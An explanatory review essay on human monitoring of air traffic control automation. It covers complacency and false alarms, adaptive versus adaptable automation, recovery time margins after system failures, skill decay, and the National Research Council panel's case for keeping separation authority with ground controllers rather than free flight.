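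Eliminating false alarms entirely would not be ideal either. Farber and Paley pointed out that a car's collision warning with no false alarms might sound only once or twice in a driver's life, just before a crash, and the driver would have no practice in responding to it. They preferred a system that also sounds when a collision is possible but the driver would probably avoid it. The panel compared this to graded warnings, which show how likely the danger is.

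### Giving the task back to the person

In Parasuraman's experiments, people monitored automation best when it was erratic. Nobody would deliberately make conflict software less reliable, but a system can interrupt the routine by occasionally returning a task to the controller.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this idea in 1996, again with a flight simulation and several simultaneous tasks. According to the National Research Council panel, a computer monitored the engines until the middle of a session, when participants took over for 10 minutes before the computer resumed. Participants detected more malfunctions while they were monitoring the engines. More usefully, they still detected more after the computer took over again. The improvement over the earlier automated period was about 66 percent and lasted about 20 minutes. The experimenters thought that doing the task manually had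 refreshed participants' memory of it.

A 66 percent improvement can still leave many failures undetected. Someone who had been catching 30 percent of them, for example, would now catch about 50 percent. If the benefit fades after 20 minutes, a person would also have to do the job by hand for 10 minutes in every 30 to keep it.

Some automation changes its share of the work during use. It is called adaptive if the machine initiates the change and adaptable if the user does. The panel saw little need for either in information automation and was more interested in using them for decisions.

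The best evidence from controllers came from Brian Hilburn, who tested experienced controllers in a simulation of airspace near Amsterdam. They used a version of the Center-TRACON tools that could detect conflicts and recommend solutions. In a baseline study, each added level of help reduced their workload. Hilburn then compared working entirely by hand, working with constant recommendations, and working with recommendations that came and went as traffic rose and fell. Workload was lowest in the last condition, especially in heavy traffic.

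Hilburn's evidence on monitoring was weaker. Controllers in the changing condition tended to monitor better, but the panel called this only a trend. Hilburn measured monitoring by how quickly controllers responded to occasional anomalies in the data link messages, which is a reasonable test of alertness but not of whether they would have noticed a bad recommendation.

### Who should decide when to switch

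In 1993, Hilburn and colleagues compared the two ways of switching automation in a flight simulation. One group could turn the automation on and off at will. The experimenters recorded that group's schedule and replayed it to a second group as if an intelligent system had chosen it. Automation helped both groups, but the group that controlled it performed better overall.

This comparison was unfair to adaptive automation in one respect. The first group presumably called for help when they needed it, but the second group got help on the first group's schedule, regardless of their own workload. A machine that responded to its own user's workload might have done better. The experiment shows that people do worse when they can neither control nor predict the switching, but it leaves open whether a well-designed adaptive system would be worse than a human at deciding when to switch.

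The 1998 panel thought that either approach could be appropriate, depending on the function and on things such as risk and time pressure, but it wanted researchers to examine adaptable automation for air traffic control. It could draw on the 1993 result and on a warning from Billings and Woods that a machine that reallocates work by itself may add to the problems it is meant to solve, because the user may not know what it is doing. A controller who thinks the computer is checking for conflicts when it has just handed that job back is in more danger than one with no automation. With adaptable automation, the user makes the switch and so knows that it has happened.

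The panel acknowledged several drawbacks. A system that reacts to small changes in workload may switch back and forth too often, and experiments had found that performance suffers when the cycles are very short, particularly if the user has no say in the switching. Splitting a task between person and machine can also hurt performance if the parts don't separate cleanly, as Vortac and Manning found in air traffic control. A year earlier, the National Research Council panel had noted in its chapter on automation that flexible arrangements can leave it unclear who is in charge.

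The panel's own evidence suggests another weakness of adaptable automation, which depends on people choosing well when to use it. In experiments, pilots and nonpilots showed little if any tendency to turn automation on more often as their tasks became harder. Adaptable automation also seems unlikely to cure complacency, because someone who trusts a system too much to check it has no obvious reason to switch it off for 10 minutes. A fixed schedule of manual work, like the one in the 1996 experiment, may reduce complacency more than leaving the choice to controllers, even if controllers like it less.

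### Controllers with an imperfect conflict aid

The panel's second report described a hypothetical controller who relied on an accurate conflict probe and missed the one conflict it failed to detect. Metzger and Parasuraman tested nearly the same situation in experiments published in 2005. In a simulation of free flight, experienced controllers used software that flagged upcoming conflicts. When the software was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment, the software was imperfect, and controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict with it than without it.

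This is hard to reconcile with the zeros recorded for the paper in the 2014 meta-analysis. The discrepancy may come from how the meta-analysis scored ties, because performance on a single conflict provides very little data. More failures would have produced firmer statistics, but the controllers would also have learned to distrust the aid, and the experiment would no longer have resembled work with a system that almost never fails.

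Metzger and Parasuraman also tracked the controllers' eye movements. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often. This finding comes much closer to the evidence Moray and Inagaki had asked for than a count of missed failures does.

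## Who keeps aircraft apart, and whether controllers can take over after a failure

A controller who notices a failure may have little time to deal with it. The National Research Council panel's 1998 model of recovery compares the time available before aircraft lose separation with the recovery response time, which is how long controllers need to respond safely. Safety depends on the margin between the two, and the panel argued that automation could shrink that margin by reducing the time available and increasing the time controllers need.

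### How automation could shrink the margin

Automation lets controllers handle more aircraft, and if airlines use the extra capacity, traffic can become denser. When a system then fails, the controller has less time to act before aircraft reach each other and fewer safe places to send them, and in the extreme case there is no safe solution.

Controllers may need longer to respond when the automation fails. Denser traffic raises their workload, and flights that leave the standard routes are harder to predict, so controllers may know less about the traffic at the time of the failure. They have also had less practice at the tasks the computer normally does. The panel assumed that a less skilled controller with a poorer grasp of the situation would respond more slowly.

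Some of these effects are uncertain. A tool that spreads out bunched aircraft can raise capacity without making traffic denser, so the National Research Council panel marked automation's effect on density as either positive or zero. It also thought that some information tools, such as displays of projected flight paths, might improve situation awareness. In its chapter of recommendations, however, the panel wrote without qualification that automation "will also increase traffic density", which is harder to defend than its earlier assessment.

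The panel drew the argument as a graph in which the time needed rises with the level of automation while the time available falls. It called the rising curve "plausible, but hypothetical" and the model behind the graph qualitative. The graph shows how the margin could disappear but not at what level of automation, so it doesn't support the panel's choice of level 4 in particular as the limit.

The table below illustrates the argument with invented numbers for the same equipment failure in the same sector, before and after new automation brings in more traffic.

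| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time available | 120 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Time the median controller needs | 50 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Time the slowest of 20 controllers needs | 100 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Margin for the median controller | 70 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Margin for the slowest controller | 20 seconds | −50 seconds |

The sector would still seem safe after the change if judged only by the median response time. But the slowest controller would need 50 seconds more than the traffic allowed, and the equipment could fail during that controller's shift. The panel warned policy makers that median and worst-case response times can have very different implications, and it wanted them to justify whichever they chose.

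Even the measured times may be too optimistic, because people in a simulation know that something improbable might happen, while a controller on an ordinary shift has little reason to expect it. The panel asked researchers to work out how to extrapolate from simulations to ordinary shifts.

### Why a low failure rate is not enough

If failures were rare enough, the margin would matter much less. Engineers estimate failure rates with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a major failure back to the smaller ones that could cause it. Suppose a main computer and its backup each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But if both computers depend on a power supply with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, that chance is about 100 times higher.

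Analysts can include a shared power supply in the tree if they think of it, but they are less likely to foresee how it will fail. The National Research Council panel doubted that any analyst would have predicted a construction worker cutting the power to New York's terminal radar facility with a backhoe.

Software is harder still to assess. If a mechanical device works well at two nearby settings, engineers can usually assume it works at the settings in between. They can't assume this about software, where a trivial clerical error can have major consequences and there are too many possible inputs to test. The panel's example was an Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in 1994 during a simulated engine failure. Its software kept flying a leveling-off maneuver calculated for full power from both engines, and the aircraft pitched up and lost speed.

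The panel still thought reliability analysis was worth doing, because it shows designers where a system is weak and where human error would matter most. But the panel distrusted the precise figures the analysis produces, so it did not want anyone to use them as a reason to neglect recovery.

### Whether unused skills fade

The National Research Council panel's two reports differ on whether controllers would lose the skills they need to take over after a failure. In 1997, the panel found "no objective evidence", from the laboratory or the field, that prolonged use of automation reduces the manual performance of pilots or controllers. A year later, it had "little doubt" that automating most functions eventually degrades manual skills.

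The later statement is an inference from general research on other kinds of work, which showed that people forget skills they don't use. The panel admitted that nobody knew much about how much skill controllers would lose. The two statements are therefore compatible, but the change in wording makes the evidence sound stronger than it was.

The 1997 report did include some cases suggesting that pilots had lost skill. In one, United Airlines trainers noticed that first officers from the DC-10 failed more often than expected when they trained to become captains on the less automated Boeing 727. The airline advised later candidates to practice manual flying more, and failures fell. Lost skill is a reasonable explanation, although these pilots were also learning a new aircraft and a new job.

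The 1998 panel suggested that controllers with software to predict conflicts might become worse at projecting flight paths in their heads but better at resolving conflicts, because they would have better information. They could still perform better overall while the software works. If it fails, they lose that information and have to rely on the weaker skill.

This explains one of the panel's most useful recommendations, that designers should ensure "failure recovery will not depend on skills that are likely to degrade". Where controllers would still have to recover manually, the panel wanted recurrent training to maintain the necessary skills. The design recommendation is hard to reconcile with the panel's premise that controllers should be able to assume manual control, since full manual control depends on many of the skills that automation leaves unused. It makes more sense as a requirement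 for emergency procedures that are simpler than normal control. For example, controllers might stop accepting new flights and concentrate on directing the existing ones out of the sector.

The National Research Council panel also wanted to limit traffic. It said traffic should never be so dense that controllers could not make decisions in time to keep aircraft apart after a failure, or so complex that they lost track of its patterns. This requirement may sacrifice more capacity than any other in the report. Airlines wanted automation partly for its extra capacity, but the rule limits traffic to what people can safely handle when the automation stops. A backup that preserved some of the automation would raise the limit.

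### What free flight's advocates wanted

Free flight creates a similar problem for controllers, except that pilots and airlines, rather than a computer, take over part of their job. RTCA, an aviation advisory organization, set out the idea in 1995. Under its definition, which the panel quoted, pilots and airlines would have "the freedom to select their path and speed" during the flight. Controllers would impose restrictions only to keep aircraft apart, avoid overloading airports, prevent unauthorized flight through special-use airspace and ensure safety. These restrictions would be limited in extent and duration, and removing any restriction would count as a move toward free flight.

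The airlines had reasonable complaints about the existing system. Its airways rarely followed the shortest path between two airports, and controllers' procedures sometimes delayed or blocked safe route changes. Separation standards also had to allow for the limited precision of radar, although satellite navigation could locate aircraft much more accurately. With more freedom, pilots could take direct routes, choose altitudes with favorable winds and fly around bad weather. The panel cited a 1997 simulation of cross-country flights in which Lee and colleagues estimated fuel savings of 6 percent, or an average time saving of 15 minutes if the aircraft burned the same amount of fuel.

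Most of these benefits come from choosing the route, which does not require pilots to take responsibility for separation. The National Research Council panel called free choice of route and schedule "strategic" free flight. Controllers still handle conflicts in this version, for example by telling one of two converging aircraft to turn. In "tactical" free flight, pilots also change course and avoid conflicts without consulting a controller.

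Some strategic free flight already existed under the FAA's national route program, which let airlines file preferred routes at high altitudes. By 1998 the agency had extended the program down to 29,000 feet. Tactical free flight had a limited precedent in the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), a cockpit system that can advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid an imminent collision. The pilot may do so without advance clearance.

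Pilots and controllers could also divide authority in several ways. Pilots could keep asking permission for each change, but ask more often and usually get it. They could announce a maneuver and proceed unless the controller vetoed it. Or they could maneuver as they chose while the controller watched and intervened only if there was danger. The veto arrangement resembles level 6 on Sheridan's scale, with a pilot in place of the computer.

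### Why the panel wanted authority on the ground

The National Research Council panel wanted authority for separation to stay "consistently and unambiguously on the ground". Its main reason was that controllers' authority is centralized, while free flight would spread authority among many pilots, dispatchers and controllers and shift it during a flight. Handovers of authority would be the most dangerous moments, such as when an aircraft entered controlled airspace or when two pilots failed to agree and a controller had to step in. The panel noted that even RTCA's plans left controllers with ultimate responsibility for separation, and argued that their authority should match that responsibility.

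A controller who steps in only when pilots fail must decide how long to wait. The panel expected the time available to deal with a conflict to range from a minute or two to 20 or 30 minutes. A controller who intervenes early may overrule pilots who would have solved the problem, but waiting uses up time the controller may need. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, called this the dilemma of management by exception. They studied it by briefing working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the rules of such a system. The panel had recommended similar walk-throughs.

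Controllers might also know less about the traffic when they did step in. People remember changes they make better than changes they watch, so a controller who chose an aircraft's new altitude is more likely to remember it than one who saw the pilot choose it. Free flight would remove some of the regular routes and altitudes that help controllers picture their sector. In a 1997 simulation by Endsley and colleagues, giving pilots more authority reduced controllers' situation awareness, and there were more losses of separation when pilots had the most authority. The panel relied on this experiment for both points, which is limited evidence for a decision about the whole national airspace.

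The efficiency argument also had weaknesses. When airlines all asked for the same favorable route, they sometimes crowded it, and controllers had to send some flights back to the routes the airlines had tried to avoid. Simulations also suggested that aircraft could save time on the way to a busy terminal area and then lose much of it waiting to enter. These problems affect free choice of route as much as pilots' responsibility for separation, but the panel was much more willing to accept free choice of route. It proposed adding many fixed direct routes, which would save airlines fuel and still let controllers learn the traffic patterns.

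The National Research Council panel recommended "extreme caution" before giving pilots more authority for separation, and extensive simulations with people before any decision to extend free flight. Its central argument was that free flight involved more uncertainties than better automation on the ground. That was a good reason to test free flight before adopting it, especially since the FAA required that changes at least not reduce safety, but a weaker reason to think that ground control would always be safer. The panel's own recovery model suggests that if a ground facility lost power, aircraft that could keep themselves apart would give controllers more time, an advantage that the panel's case for centralized authority leaves out.

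### Parasuraman's tests with controllers

After the panel finished, Parasuraman and his colleagues tested how well controllers could monitor traffic that they were not controlling. In a 2001 experiment, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman had fewer than 20 certified controllers work in a simulator. The controllers sometimes actively controlled the traffic and sometimes only monitored it, as they would under an advanced form of free flight. They performed each role with moderate traffic, averaging 11 aircraft, and with heavy traffic, averaging 17. When they detected a conflict, they issued clearances to resolve it if they were controlling the traffic, or clicked a button if they were only monitoring it. The experimenters used the same traffic for both roles but rotated the sector and changed its labels, so that differences in performance would reflect the role and not the particular conflicts.

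An unsigned online summary of the experiment, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, reports that active controllers detected conflicts an average of 251 seconds in advance, compared with 197 seconds for monitors. Monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes in heavy traffic but caused no delay in moderate traffic. A two-minute delay could use up all the time available in the most urgent conflicts the panel had described.

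This supports the panel's preference for keeping controllers active, but controllers missed about 65 percent of potential conflicts in heavy traffic and 15 percent in moderate traffic, with no significant difference between active control and monitoring. Keeping authority on the ground would therefore not have made the heavy traffic safe. The results support the panel's limit on traffic density at least as strongly as its position on authority.

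Monitoring delayed controllers' detections without significantly reducing their workload. However, the traffic did not follow the structured routes they were used to, and Metzger and Parasuraman thought that experience with such airspace might reduce the problem.

In *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight*, Duley, Masalonis, Parasuraman and colleagues (2001) looked more closely at aircraft that separate themselves. En route controllers monitored a sector with a 50-mile radius in four 30-minute scenarios, again with either 11 or 17 aircraft. At each traffic level, one scenario included conflicts and aircraft that changed altitude or speed to avoid them, and the other included neither. The researchers counted a conflict only when two aircraft came within 5 nautical miles laterally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other, at which point red circles appeared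 around both.

Their measures of performance and workload showed that controllers had difficulty detecting conflicts. A red circle appeared only after aircraft had lost separation, so to prevent a loss, controllers had to anticipate it from the traffic. But the four scenarios varied the traffic and not who controlled it, so Metzger and Parasuraman's comparison is better evidence that monitoring itself causes part of the difficulty.

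Free flight has done better in some other simulations. In one coordinated set of studies, controllers managed heavy traffic from the ground and pilots managed the same traffic from the air. Performance did not differ substantially where the results could be compared. This weakens the claim that pilots are worse at keeping aircraft apart, but it does not show that a controller could take over from them in an emergency.

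### Who separates aircraft now

Controllers still keep aircraft apart, as the panel wanted. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), which covers modernization in Europe and the United States, describes en route controllers as responsible for separation, sequencing and handoffs in their sectors. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), written partly by researchers at the British air traffic control company NATS, concludes that after half a century of research "any decision automation in ATC still seems distant". That is too sweeping if it includes routine tasks such as automated handoffs, but it fits the decisions that worried the panel most, such as which aircraft to turn.

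The panel's limit on decision automation may have had little to do with this outcome. According to *Solution space path planning* (2026), few of the many tools for supporting controllers' decisions have reached real operations, because controllers' acceptance is limited. Most therefore never reached the stage where someone had to decide whether they should act without approval.

The tools that controllers do use can help them but also add to their work. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of air traffic control in the United Kingdom, includes an account of a conflict-warning tool whose alerts were spurious at least half the time, so its users had to become good at weeding them out. The false alarm rate in Parasuraman's example was far higher, at 59 in 60.

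Some of the new airspace resembles the panel's alternative to free flight. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* explains that "systemised" airspace replaces many of controllers' individual instructions with predefined routes that aircraft follow by satellite navigation. European planners promote such routes, and the FAA has introduced them for departures and arrivals in busy metropolitan areas. In the paper's design, the routes stay 7 nautical miles apart even through turns, so aircraft on neighboring routes remain separated regardless of their positions along them.

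Routes like these could give controllers more time after a failure, because some aircraft would remain separated without instructions. Controllers would still have to deal with aircraft that catch up with each other on the same route or climb through another's altitude. Because the routes need little intervention, controllers would also spend more time monitoring, and Metzger and Parasuraman's participants were slower to detect conflicts in heavy traffic when they had that role.
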